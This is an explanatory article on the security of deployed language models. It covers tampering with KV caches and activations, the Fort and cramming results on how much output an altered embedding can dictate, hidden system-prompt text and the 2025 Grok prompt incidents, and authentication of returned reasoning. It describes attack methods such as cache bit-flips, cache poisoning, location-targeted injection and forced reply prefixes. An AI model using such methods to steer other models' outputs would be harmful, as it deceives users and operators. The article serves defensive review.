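# Securing Deployed Language Models Against Hidden Context and Tampering With Internal State

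## How a language model carries earlier context into later output

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. Most current models use a design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A company that deploys such a model offers it through a chat window or a programming interface. Software called a serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, runs the model for many requests at once. The customers or user groups that share the system are called its tenants.

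People see only the text of a deployment, and they usually check that text when they worry about security. The model computes a very large set of numbers from the text, and the next word depends on those numbers. Serving engines keep them in memory, move them between machines and reuse them for other requests. Someone who can alter the numbers, or insert text the user never sees into the context, can change an answer while the conversation on the screen looks normal. Hidden context is the general term for text or internal state that influences the output but is not visible to the user or reviewer.

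### From text to the next token

Software first splits the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a page of the vLLM engine's documentation, the question "What's in this image?", with its formatting markers and a marker for the picture, becomes ten integers, starting with 1, 3, 7493 and 1681.

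The model then replaces each integer with an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned for that token during training. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token. OPT-13B, an older open model with 13 billion parameters, uses 5,120. Images also enter the model as embeddings. In the vLLM example, the engine replaces the image's single marker with a run of placeholders, 41 in the illustration, and fills them with embeddings computed from the image. These don't have to match the embedding of any token in the vocabulary, and the rest of the network processes them in the same way as text embeddings.

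From there the embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 40 of them in OPT-13B. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text. The two main parts of a layer are a feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately, and attention, which mixes information between positions. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the paper that introduced vLLM, point out that every component other than attention works position by position. So the first line of a long conversation can affect the last line of the reply only through attention, either directly or through tokens the model wrote in between.

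At the top of the stack the model turns the activations at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The engine picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{n-1})$$

### The attention formula

Attention begins with three multiplications. At each position *i*, the layer multiplies the current activations by three learned matrices and gets three vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then computes

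$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

The score *s* measures how relevant position *j* is to position *i*. It is the product of query *i* and key *j*, divided by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in each query or key vector. Vaswani and colleagues include this division because the scores of long vectors otherwise tend to grow so large that training becomes very slow. Taking the exponentials of the scores and dividing by their sum gives positive weights that add up to one. The output *o* is the average of the values under these weights. Each layer runs several such calculations in parallel, called heads, with eight per layer in the original design.

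The sums run from 1 to *i*, so each position uses keys and values only from itself and earlier positions. (During training, the software enforces this with a mask that gives later positions a weight of zero.) This matters for security because the key and value at position 5, for example, are available to every later position, and later text cannot change them. Some models, however, restrict certain layers to a recent stretch of text. If someone alters the key and value, the alteration lasts for the rest of the request unless the software discards or recomputes them.

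A toy example makes the consequence concrete. Suppose a model has one head, its values are single numbers, and the current position draws on two earlier ones. They hold the values 1 and 0 and receive the weights 0.7 and 0.3. The output is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Now someone changes the first stored value to −1:

0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.7

The text, tokens, query and both weights are the same, but the output has changed sign. A change in a value changes the attention output by that amount multiplied by the position's weight, a rule that Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) state for real models in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*. Here the value changed by −2, so the output changed by −1.4. The same change to the second value would have changed the output by only −0.6. Altering a key affects the output less directly, because it changes the weights, which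 must still add up to one. If a damaged key cut the first weight to 0.2, the second would rise to 0.8 and the output would fall to 0.2.

A real model has dozens of layers above this one, and they may amplify the disturbance or cancel it. The arithmetic shows the mechanism but not its strength, which has to be measured in experiments on altered activations.

### What the KV cache saves

The model uses the keys and values of all earlier positions to generate each new token. These don't change once computed, so serving engines store them in the key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

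In the prompt phase, often called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In the generation phase, it handles one token per step. It computes a query, a key and a value for the newest token only, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with everything stored there. Without a cache, the engine would have to recompute keys and values for all *T* tokens at step *T*, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *HIJACKKV*. Reading the stored entries still takes longer as the text grows.

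Storing keys and values for earlier tokens takes memory. Kwon and colleagues calculated that OPT-13B needs 800 kilobytes per token, because it stores a key and a value of 5,120 numbers each in all 40 layers, at two bytes per number. A single request of 2,048 tokens can take up to 1.6 gigabytes. A reviewer who reads the transcript sees only the text, not the about 410,000 numbers the model holds for each token. These figures are from 2023 and describe a model that is now old, so other models will differ.

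In a transformer's first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. From the second layer up, they also reflect the preceding text, because attention has mixed in information from earlier positions. The word "bank" therefore has different cached keys and values after a paragraph about rivers than after a paragraph about loans. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) expresses this as an inequality between the cache for a passage processed after other text and the cache for the same passage processed alone. This mixing is how a transformer takes context into account, but it also means that the cached state of a harmless passage can carry traces of text that is no longer visible.

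### Sharing the cache between requests

Many requests to the same service begin with the same company instructions, tool definitions or long reference document. When a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, prefix caching lets the engine reuse the keys and values it already has for those tokens and compute only the rest.

vLLM divides the cache into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and keeps a block table for each request that records where in memory its blocks are. To find reusable blocks it looks up a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a block's tokens and all the tokens before it. Only full blocks count. In one of vLLM's worked examples the blocks hold four tokens and a new prompt of 14 tokens shares its first ten with an earlier request. The engine reuses two blocks, or eight tokens, and computes the other six, because the third block matches only halfway.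 Both requests then read the same physical copy of the two shared blocks. When a request ends, its blocks stay available for reuse until the engine needs the space, and the ones that have gone unused longest go first. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, prefix caching has been on by default since version 0.6.0, and a popular block can stay in memory indefinitely.

Commercial providers do the same and call it prompt caching. According to OpenAI's guide, its cache holds the key and value tensors, not the tokens, and the entire prefix has to match. That prefix starts with a system message from OpenAI that the developer does not see, followed by tool definitions, the developer's instructions and the conversation. At the usual rates for OpenAI's recent models, sending the same prefix ten times costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with 10 times as much without the cache. Anthropic's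 *Prompt caching* documentation lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.20 per million for tokens read from the cache. Because of these savings, few operators will address the security questions by turning caching off.

Providers differ in where they keep the cached state and for how long. Anthropic holds it only in memory, for a minimum of five minutes or an hour depending on what the customer pays for. OpenAI may write it in encrypted form to storage attached to the graphics processors and keep it for up to 24 hours. Microsoft's *prompt caching* page says Azure has an extended option that also lasts up to 24 hours and moves the tensors to the same kind of storage when memory is full. OpenAI and Anthropic do not share caches between organizations, and Microsoft does not share them between Azure subscriptions, but a single organization or subscription may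 serve thousands of unrelated people.

### Why reading the prompt does not verify the cache

Zhang and colleagues argue that prefix caching should be safe because a transformer is deterministic and each position depends only on what precedes it. If two requests begin with the same tokens, the model would compute the same keys and values for those tokens, so reusing the stored ones changes nothing. They conclude that an attacker cannot manipulate the output through a prefix cache without the system-level privileges needed to modify the cache. Anthropic likewise promises customers that they will get the same response with caching as without it.

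The argument is sound if the cache still holds the numbers the tokens produced, but the lookup does not check this. vLLM computes its hash from the tokens and a few other identifiers, not from the stored keys and values. Yamamoto and Matsuura, who examined a 2026 version of the engine, note that it treats finished blocks as unchangeable only by convention. The memory remains writable, and they found no checksum or similar protection on the shared blocks. If someone changes the stored 1 to −1 in the toy example, the hash still matches and the engine records an ordinary cache hit. The log shows the prompt exactly as the user sent it, so an auditor reading it would not see the change.

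In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) asked four Qwen 3 models for a technical explanation of espresso extraction. Partway through the answer, they replaced part of the cache with state that the same model had computed for a text on the life cycle of stars. The prompt was unchanged, but the answer switched to stars in 64 of 324 configurations, about a fifth. All 64 were runs that replaced the state in every layer; replacing it in a quarter of the layers never changed the topic. Some answers that had switched to nebulae and supernovae still ended with a table of espresso variables, which the researchers attribute to the part of the cache they had left intact.

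Verifying a cache requires computation rather than reading. An operator can recompute the keys and values from the tokens and compare them with the cached ones, but this repeats the work the cache was meant to save. Alternatively, the engine can compute a checksum of the numbers when it stores them and check it before reuse. This takes little computation and catches later changes, but the checksum will still match if the state was already wrong when it was stored.

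The argument for prefix caching also overlooks software bugs. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) reports a flaw in cache reuse through which one request could corrupt the answer to another without any write access. The researchers ran each victim prompt alone, then next to an ordinary request, then next to a request that triggered the flaw. They counted the output as corrupted only if the first two conditions had given stable results and the third gave an answer that differed from the known correct one or lacked the expected final-answer marker. When they replaced the triggering text with unrelated material, in one case just a long run of digits, the corrupted answers remained bit-for-bit identical.

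### Altered state, malicious text and stolen data

That last result differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Prompt injection works through its wording, which is present in the input, where a filter or a reviewer can look for it. In the fuzzing study, the trigger instead disturbed the engine's internal state, and its wording had no effect. The victim's own prompt and its place in the schedule determined the output.

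Prompt injection and cache tampering need different defences. A filter that scans text cannot detect a change to the cache. A checksum on the cache cannot detect prompt injection, because state computed correctly from a malicious instruction is still intact. Unseen text, such as a provider's system message, is hidden from the user like a change to the cache, but it consists of tokens that whoever runs the system can log and read.

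A second distinction is between integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that nobody has altered or replaced data without authorisation. Confidentiality concerns who can learn what the data contain. *BlockJack* (2026) describes an attack on vLLM-style block tables that can violate either one. The attack induces a hardware fault that changes a table entry, so that a request reads the wrong blocks. If the fault affects the attacker's request, that request reads the victim's cached state, which violates confidentiality. If it affects the victim's request, the victim's answer draws on state that came from the attacker, which violates integrity.

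Most caches also have a milder confidentiality problem, even when they work correctly. An attacker can submit guesses at what others have sent and watch for signs of a cache hit, such as a faster response. To help prevent this, OpenAI suggests separate cache keys for each customer or user, and vLLM offers a "salt", an extra value in the hash that keeps groups of users apart. These measures limit who can reuse a block but do not verify that the numbers inside it are right. Similarly, encryption can hide data from a thief but does not by itself reveal that someone has replaced it.

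### Levels of access

How much this matters for a deployment depends on what an attacker can access. The published attacks rely on six kinds of access.

| Access | What it allows | What it does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text requests | Sending prompts and documents | Choosing the model's internal numbers directly |
| Submission of embeddings | Sending lists of numbers in place of tokens | Editing state that belongs to other requests |
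| A shared cache | Leaving state that other tenants' requests may reuse; observing cache hits | Overwriting stored keys and values at will |
| Write access to cache storage | Replacing keys and values where they are stored or while they travel | Changing the model's weights or the visible prompt |
| Influence over hardware memory | Causing faults in stored bits | Writing arbitrary data freely |
| Control of the serving software | Changing prompts, cache, weights and logs | Very little |

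The table orders the kinds of access roughly from less control to more, which is a poor guide to how hard each is to get. An attacker who can only send ordinary text requests, with no direct access to the cache, can sometimes reach other people's cached state if the engine's rule for reuse is loose enough. Zhang and colleagues showed this for position-independent reuse, in which the engine reuses the cached state of a matching passage even when different text came before it. Whether a shared cache threatens integrity or mainly privacy therefore depends a good deal on the rule for reuse.

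Attackers can gain write access to the cache through ordinary mistakes. Ganesh and colleagues describe systems that store cached prefixes where an attacker can modify them, and systems that send them between trusted and untrusted components, where an attacker can intercept them. The second situation is plausible in any large installation. vLLM's *Security* page warns that all communication between machines in a multi-machine deployment, including KV cache transfers, is insecure by default and should run on an isolated network. An operator who misses this warning may give cache access to anyone who can get onto the network.

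In Rowhammer, the best-known hardware attack, an attacker reads rows of memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Researchers have demonstrated it on graphics processors. Yamamoto and Matsuura consider an attacker who is a tenant on the same machine with no special software privileges. They acknowledge that nobody had yet used Rowhammer to hit a chosen prefix block, so they flipped the bits in software to find out how bad a successful hit would be.

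Once an attacker controls the serving software, the distinctions in the table no longer matter. Checks that run on the same machine don't help either, because the attacker can switch them off. An attacker can gain this control through the cache. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 567*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in a vLLM service that moves KV caches between machines. An attacker could take over the server by sending the service malicious data. The flaw affected only installations that used this service with the older V0 engine, and the developers had intended the service to be reachable only from a private network.

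## Estimating how much control altered activations give

In December 2023, Stanislav Fort, an independent researcher in Prague, released *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, an early attempt to measure how many tokens of a real model's output an attacker can dictate by altering the activations at one position of the input.

The tests covered eight small open models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Five came from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained for scientific study. Microsoft made two others, Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, and the smallest was TinyStories-33M. Fort had white-box access, meaning access to every model's weights and internal computations. The contexts and targets were random tokens, so a model could not produce the target just by knowing English.

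Fort changed the activations immediately after the embedding layer, before any attention, and set no limit on the size of the changes, so the attacker could in effect replace a token's embedding with any list of numbers. In one example, the context was a simple sum. Altering 25 of the 1,024 numbers for its first token made the model answer "turtle", and altering all 1,024 made it output a 40-token poem.

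*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), the peer-reviewed ICLR conference version, covers the same eight models and no larger ones.

### The attack multiplier

Fort varied the number of altered positions and the length of the target. Short targets came out almost entirely right and very long ones almost entirely wrong. The length at which half the target tokens were right served as the measure of control, and it grew roughly in proportion to the number of altered positions:

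$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

Here *a* is the number of positions whose activations the attacker alters, *t*<sub>max</sub> is the target length at the halfway mark, and κ, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens per altered position. In Pythia-1.4B, *t*<sub>max</sub> was 124 tokens with one altered position, 262 with two, 511 with four and 910 with eight.

Fort also tested a single change that had to work in several contexts at once, with a different target in each. The number of tokens it could control roughly halved each time the number of contexts doubled, from 71 with two contexts to 34 with four and 17 with eight. This matters in practice because an attacker often cannot predict the exact text around the altered position. However, Fort knew all the contexts in advance, so these experiments do not test how well a change works in a context its maker has never seen.

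### Attack resistance

Fort's explanation for κ is a matter of counting bits. An attacker who can set every number at a position controls far more bits than it takes to specify one output token, so one position should be able to dictate many tokens. The attack resistance χ measures how far a real model falls short of that ideal:

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

Here, *d* is the number of activations at one position, *p* is the number of bits that store each activation, and *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The numerator is therefore the number of bits the attacker controls at one position. In the denominator, log₂ *V* is the number of bits needed to pick one token, and multiplying it by κ gives the number of output bits the attacker controls as a result.

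Pythia-1.4B has *d* = 2,048, *p* = 16, *V* = 50,304 and κ = 128.4. The attacker controls 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits of input. Each output token takes log₂ 50,304 ≈ 15.6 bits, so 128.4 tokens take about 2,005 bits. The ratio of input to output bits is χ ≈ 16.3, so the attacker uses about 16 bits of input for every bit of output. If χ were 1, the attacker could dictate about 2,100 tokens from the same position.

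If χ were the same for every model, an operator could calculate κ from the width *d* alone, and so estimate an untested model's exposure from its specification sheet. Fort's abstract calls χ "remarkably stable" at between about 16 and 25, but the individual results are less consistent.

| Model | Width *d* | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
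| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

Four of the eight models fall outside the range in the abstract. Two are just outside it, but Phi-1 has a χ of 49, about twice the upper end. Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B all have a width of 2,048 and nearly the same vocabulary size, yet their multipliers range from 43 to 128, so something other than width, perhaps the training, makes a threefold difference. The straight line also fits Phi-1 poorly. In that model, one altered position controlled 32 tokens, while four controlled 205, or about 51 per position.

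Pythia-2.8B is wider than Pythia-1.4B, so with the same χ its κ would be about 160, but Fort measured 105, less than for the smaller model. With a single altered position, the two models gave almost identical results, 123.7 and 124.2 tokens, so the gap in κ comes from the other settings in the fit and is not good evidence that the larger model resists better.

Fort's text also gives κ for Pythia-1.4B as about 119, while the table gives 128.4. The lower figure comes from runs that varied the number of positions and contexts. The higher one adds runs in which the attacker could alter only some of the numbers at each position. Fort considers the two consistent, but they differ by about twice their combined margin of error. For Pythia-160M, the table gives 36.2 and the plot gives 31.2. Discrepancies of 10 or 15 per cent don't affect the main finding, but they are a reason not to draw conclusions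 from small differences between models.

Even a constant χ would be an observation about the models tested, not a law. The available theory is much weaker. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a common kind of network block can produce any output if its input can be any list of numbers, but it does not establish how many tokens one position can control.

### Activations compared with tokens

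To compare this with the control tokens give, Fort ran a second experiment on Pythia-70M, replacing tokens at the start of a 40-token context with others from the vocabulary. He needed about 12 replacements to force one chosen output token and 33 to force four. The multiplier for tokens was about 0.12, meaning an attacker had to replace roughly eight tokens for each output token controlled. For activations in the same model it was 24.2, so altering one position controlled about 24 output tokens.

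That is a 200-fold difference, and most of it follows from the bit count. A position in this model holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits of activations, but choosing a token supplies only 15.6 bits, about 525 times fewer. Tokens were more efficient per bit, with a χ of 8.3 compared with 21.7 for activations. Fort finds this unsurprising, since training had prepared the model for tokens and not for arbitrary numbers. Fort's search for replacement tokens was simple, and a better search might narrow the 200-fold difference.

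An interface that accepts only text therefore denies an attacker a great deal of control, but the 0.12 figure applies only to forcing *random* tokens by brute-force substitution. A request for a well-known poem can produce hundreds of predictable tokens from a handful of words, because the model responds to the meaning of the request. Prompt injection also works through meaning, and κ does not measure it.

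### How distance weakens the effect

In Fort's standard runs, the attacker altered every position in the context, so no other text separated the altered activations from the output. In a real conversation, there would usually be other text in between. Fort tested this on Pythia-70M by inserting random tokens after the altered position. κ did not visibly fall up to about 100 tokens of separation. Beyond that, it fell linearly with the logarithm of the distance, and it was still about 8 at 2,000 tokens, almost the model's full context length.

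Extending that line would bring κ to zero at around 9,000 tokens, but the extrapolation is unreliable. It comes from the narrowest of the eight models, and nobody has published the same curve for a model that reads hundreds of thousands of tokens. Random filler also differs from a system message or a coherent conversation, either of which could compete with the altered position more or less strongly. The test does show that a few paragraphs of ordinary text will not remove the effect of an earlier alteration.

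### What "control" means in these figures

Fort's measure of control is looser than the wording of the abstract, where controlling the "exact prediction" of up to 1,000 tokens suggests that the model would write out a passage of that length word for word. At *t*<sub>max</sub>, by definition, half the target tokens are wrong. Fort also scored each token with the correct earlier target tokens in place, whereas a deployed model has to continue from whatever it has written, including its mistakes.

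*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The paper studies compression rather than attacks, and looks for a single embedding that makes an unmodified model reproduce a given text. Three of Meta's open Llama models predicted about 99 per cent of the tokens correctly when given the correct earlier ones. When they generated the text freely, accuracy fell below half a per cent. Almost all the errors in the first test were on the first two tokens, and in free generation the models never recovered from a wrong start.

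So κ cannot stand for the length of an exact passage, although exact passages are possible. When Tarasov and colleagues required perfect reproduction, one embedding made Llama-3.1-8B write an average of 1,438 tokens of book text, and Pythia-1.4B an average of 430. Both figures assume that the model always picks its most likely token, as Fort's do. Many deployments pick partly at random, which makes long exact passages less reliable. If the model gave each intended token a 99 per cent chance, a 100-token passage would come out intact only about 37 per cent of the time, while a one-word answer would hardly be affected.

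### Larger and newer models

No published study up to December 2026 appears to have repeated Fort's experiment on a larger model. The closest work is compression research, which measures nearly the same thing. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, placed one freely chosen embedding before the text and counted how many tokens a model could reproduce with 99 per cent accuracy, again with the correct earlier tokens supplied. Their theoretical maximum is Fort's formula with χ set to 1.

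| Model | Fort: random tokens, half correct | Kuratov and colleagues: random words, 99% correct | Tarasov and colleagues: book text, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 70 | 72 | – |
| Pythia-1.4B | 128 | 139 | 430 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 105 | 141 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | 316 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 792 | 1,438 |

Fort's results nearly match those of Kuratov and colleagues for the two smaller Pythia models, which is reassuring because the two studies defined success very differently. Pythia-2.8B again did no better than Pythia-1.4B. The Llama models are far more controllable. Llama-3.2-1B has the same width as Pythia-1.4B and fewer parameters, yet one embedding controlled more than twice as many tokens.

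Putting the Llama-3.1-8B result into Fort's formula (*d* = 4,096, *V* = 128,256) gives a χ of about 5, well below anything Fort found. This overstates the change because the formula counts every output token as 17 bits, the information in a random pick from the whole vocabulary. Kuratov and colleagues drew their random words from a dictionary, and a model can often guess the end of a word from its beginning, so many tokens carry less information. They also measured the information the embedding actually supplied. For Llama-3.1-8B this was about 4,540 bits, or one for every 14 the attacker controls. The same calculation for Pythia-1.4B gives one for every 30. By either method, Llama-3.1-8B gives an attacker two to three times as much control per bit as Pythia-1.4B.

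Kuratov and colleagues suspect that better training lets a model make fuller use of its embeddings. If they are right, upgrading to a stronger model may increase exposure to this kind of alteration. But size alone is a poor guide to capacity. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) had models generate a whole text from two embeddings in one pass, without reading back their own output. Capacity for random words doubled from 256 to 512 tokens between the 1-billion and 8-billion Llama models, but stayed at about 90 in Pythia models from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that capacity rises with a model's depth and width, but in their data Qwen3-8B reached 774 tokens, about half as many as the similarly sized Llama model.

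The most useful comparison for a security reviewer is between two results on the same model and collection of books. In 2025, Kuratov and colleagues got Pythia-1.4B to reproduce 160 tokens. A year later, Tarasov and colleagues got it to reproduce 430 under a stricter standard, because the search had improved. Fort describes the 2023 results as "upper-bound" scaling laws. This is fair in that the attacker has complete freedom over the altered positions, but the results are not a maximum for what such an attacker could achieve.

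### Using the result in a security review

Nobody in this line of work attacked a deployed system. The models are small by current commercial standards, and Fort's were not trained to refuse harmful requests. The attacks also did not have to get past a system message or output filter. An attacker would need the model's weights, which are public for open-weight models but hard to get for closed ones. Fort did not test whether a change computed on one model works on another.

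κ also does not carry over directly to tampering with a KV cache. Fort altered activations at the bottom of the network, so every layer then processed them. Overwriting cached keys and values is a different intervention with its own measurements.

A model with a low κ is also not necessarily safe, because many harmful outputs are short, such as an approval, the name of a tool, or a changed account number. Even Pythia-70M at 2,000 tokens of separation had a multiplier of 8, more than enough for a one-word decision. For a reviewer, the difference between 43 and 128 matters much less than whether an outsider can set activations at all. Fort points out that most commercial models accept only tokens, and names two exceptions: retrieval systems that feed documents to the model as numbers, and models that take images. Any interface that accepts embeddings is also an exception.

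An operator might be able to spot such an alteration from its side effects, which Tarasov and colleagues found to be large. When they added an optimised embedding that encoded the original text, and left that text in the context, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, fell from 62 to 41 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent. The model produced no usable answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions that it had to answer in writing. A random embedding did almost no harm. The optimised embedding also drew 20 to 60 per cent of the attention in some middle layers.

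These signs suggest tampering but are not yet enough to detect it reliably. The researchers optimised for exact reproduction and did nothing to preserve the model's other abilities, so their results don't show how much damage a less ambitious alteration would cause. The heavy attention to the embedding was also a symptom of the damage rather than its cause. Blocking the embedding in the late layers, where it drew the most attention, changed little, while blocking it in the first several layers brought the HellaSwag score back to normal.

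## Controlling who writes the unseen text at the start of the context

Few outsiders can alter a model's activations. It is much easier to write part of the text that reaches the model before the user's question, and users rarely see that text.

The unseen text includes the system prompt, the instructions that a provider or a deploying company places ahead of the conversation. The application may add stored facts about the user, called memories, and passages retrieved from documents or the web. With an open-weight model, a small program called a chat template then joins everything into one text and inserts the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Many interfaces keep no history on the server, so the client (the program that calls the model) resends the earlier turns with every request. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the client may send that reasoning back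 too.

| Unseen text | Who can write it | What record a change leaves |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider, the deploying company, anyone who can edit the code that assembles it | A version history, if every change goes through a repository |
| Chat template | The model's publisher, anyone who repackages the model, the operator | A different file hash, but nothing in an ordinary chat log |
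| Stored memories | The user, the application, and often the model, which may save something it read | A database entry, often without its source |
| Retrieved passages | Anyone who can edit the documents or web pages | The document's edit history, if it has one |
| Earlier turns resent by the client | The user or the client's developer | None, unless the server kept its own copy |
| Earlier reasoning | The model, and the client if nothing protects the text | A failed check, if the provider signed or encrypted it |

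These categories can overlap. In December 2024 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, described findings by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, so it contained text that users had chosen themselves. Attackers could also use these details to write posts with malicious instructions that took effect only for readers with a certain name or in a certain country, so a tester elsewhere would have noticed nothing.

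An investigator needs a log of the complete text the model received, with the origin of each part marked, because the developers' prompt files record only what they intended to send.

### The May 2025 change to Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's reply bot on the social network X. xAI said only that the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", in a statement reproduced in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company did not publish the altered wording, name the person responsible or explain how the change got past its approval process.

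Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is little evidence, in unrelated conversations, including one about why enterprise software is hard to replace. The replies were coherent and some cited farm murder statistics, so the only visible sign of a problem was that they were off topic. When a user asked Grok about it, its reply attributed the behavior to "some rogue employee". That explanation was generated text like any other reply, so it isn't a reliable record of what happened.

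xAI admitted that someone had circumvented its existing code review for prompt changes, and it announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

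Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote in a since-deleted post that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also defended leaving the prompts unprotected, saying users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do.

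### What became of the three measures

On 8 July 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. xAI had made this change deliberately, and outsiders could read it and object because the instructions were published.

But Grok had also begun posting antisemitic messages, and the published prompts were misleading about the cause. Willison first guessed that the new lines in the repository were to blame. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI then traced the behaviour to an update made late on 7 July in an "upstream code path". xAI blamed several instructions, including one that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text had never appeared in any version of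 the published prompts.

The faulty update was active for 16 hours, according to the California television station KEYT, although xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring two months earlier. The prompt may not have been the only cause. Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, pointed out that a small prompt change doesn't make other companies' models racist, which suggests that Grok's training had left it unusually easy to steer.

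xAI published further prompt changes that month. Willison described the process as manual and urged the company to make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave December 2025 as the date of the repository's last update. Either xAI had left those prompts alone for about seven months or it had stopped publishing the changes, and an outsider could not tell which. In July 2026 xAI did release the source code of Grok Build, its coding tool, including the prompts. The code arrived as a single commit, with no earlier history to inspect.

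Less information is available about the review process. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) and *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (June 2026) both list system prompts among the company's safeguards, but neither list explains how xAI approves changes to them. The 2026 document names insiders among the threats that its security measures should address, and it limits staff access by role. Such limits would be the right kind of control if they cover the live prompt, but the document doesn't specify whether they do.

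### Text that returns through the client

Even when a company controls its own prompt, the client can rewrite the conversation that follows. Providers have focused on protecting the model's earlier reasoning, which is only part of that conversation.

Anthropic attaches a signature to each block of Claude's reasoning. According to its guide to extended thinking, the server uses the signature to verify that Claude generated the block a client returns. If Claude has paused its reasoning to use a tool, the developer must return the blocks from that turn unmodified. In Claude 4 models, the readable text is usually a summary, and the signature field contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. The developer therefore returns text that influences the next answer but that only Anthropic can read.

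OpenAI can keep the reasoning on its own servers, and the developer then continues a conversation by sending the previous response's identifier. For customers who don't allow storage, OpenAI's reasoning guide describes encrypted reasoning items, which the client returns with the next request. As with a stored cache, encryption alone would not reveal edits, but most modern encryption schemes also authenticate the data, which makes edits detectable.

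A simple form of authentication shows what a server can conclude from such a check. The provider holds a secret key *k* and computes a tag *t* from the reasoning block *m*:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m)$$

MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can feasibly forge without the key. When the block comes back, the server recomputes the tag and checks that it matches. A match shows that someone with the key tagged this text and that it has not changed since. It does not show that the reasoning is correct or harmless, because the provider would also tag reasoning based on a malicious web page.

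The tag above also remains valid if someone moves the block into a different conversation. To prevent this, a server can include a conversation identifier *c* and the tag of the previous message:

$$t_n = \mathrm{MAC}_k(c,\, t_{n-1},\, m_n)$$

If a client deletes the third of ten messages, the check fails at the fourth, because its tag was computed from the third message's tag. The client can still drop the last few messages and resume from an earlier point, because every remaining tag is genuine. To detect this, the server must store at least the latest tag. These formulas are textbook constructions, not descriptions of Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems, and an operator shouldn't assume that a provider's signature covers more than the block it comes with.

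Ordinary replies usually have no such protection. Both companies' interfaces accept earlier assistant messages as plain text, so a client can show the model an answer it never gave. Developers use this legitimately, for example to supply sample answers, but it means a client's transcript is not evidence of what the model wrote.

Some interfaces let the client write the first words of the model's next reply, and the model continues from there. Developers used this to force a particular format, but it also lets a client commit the model to agreeing before it has considered the request. Anthropic removed the option with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and requests that use it on that model now return an error, though earlier assistant messages are still allowed. Operators who run open models have to set this limit themselves, since vLLM, for example, lets a request leave the final message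 open for the model to continue.
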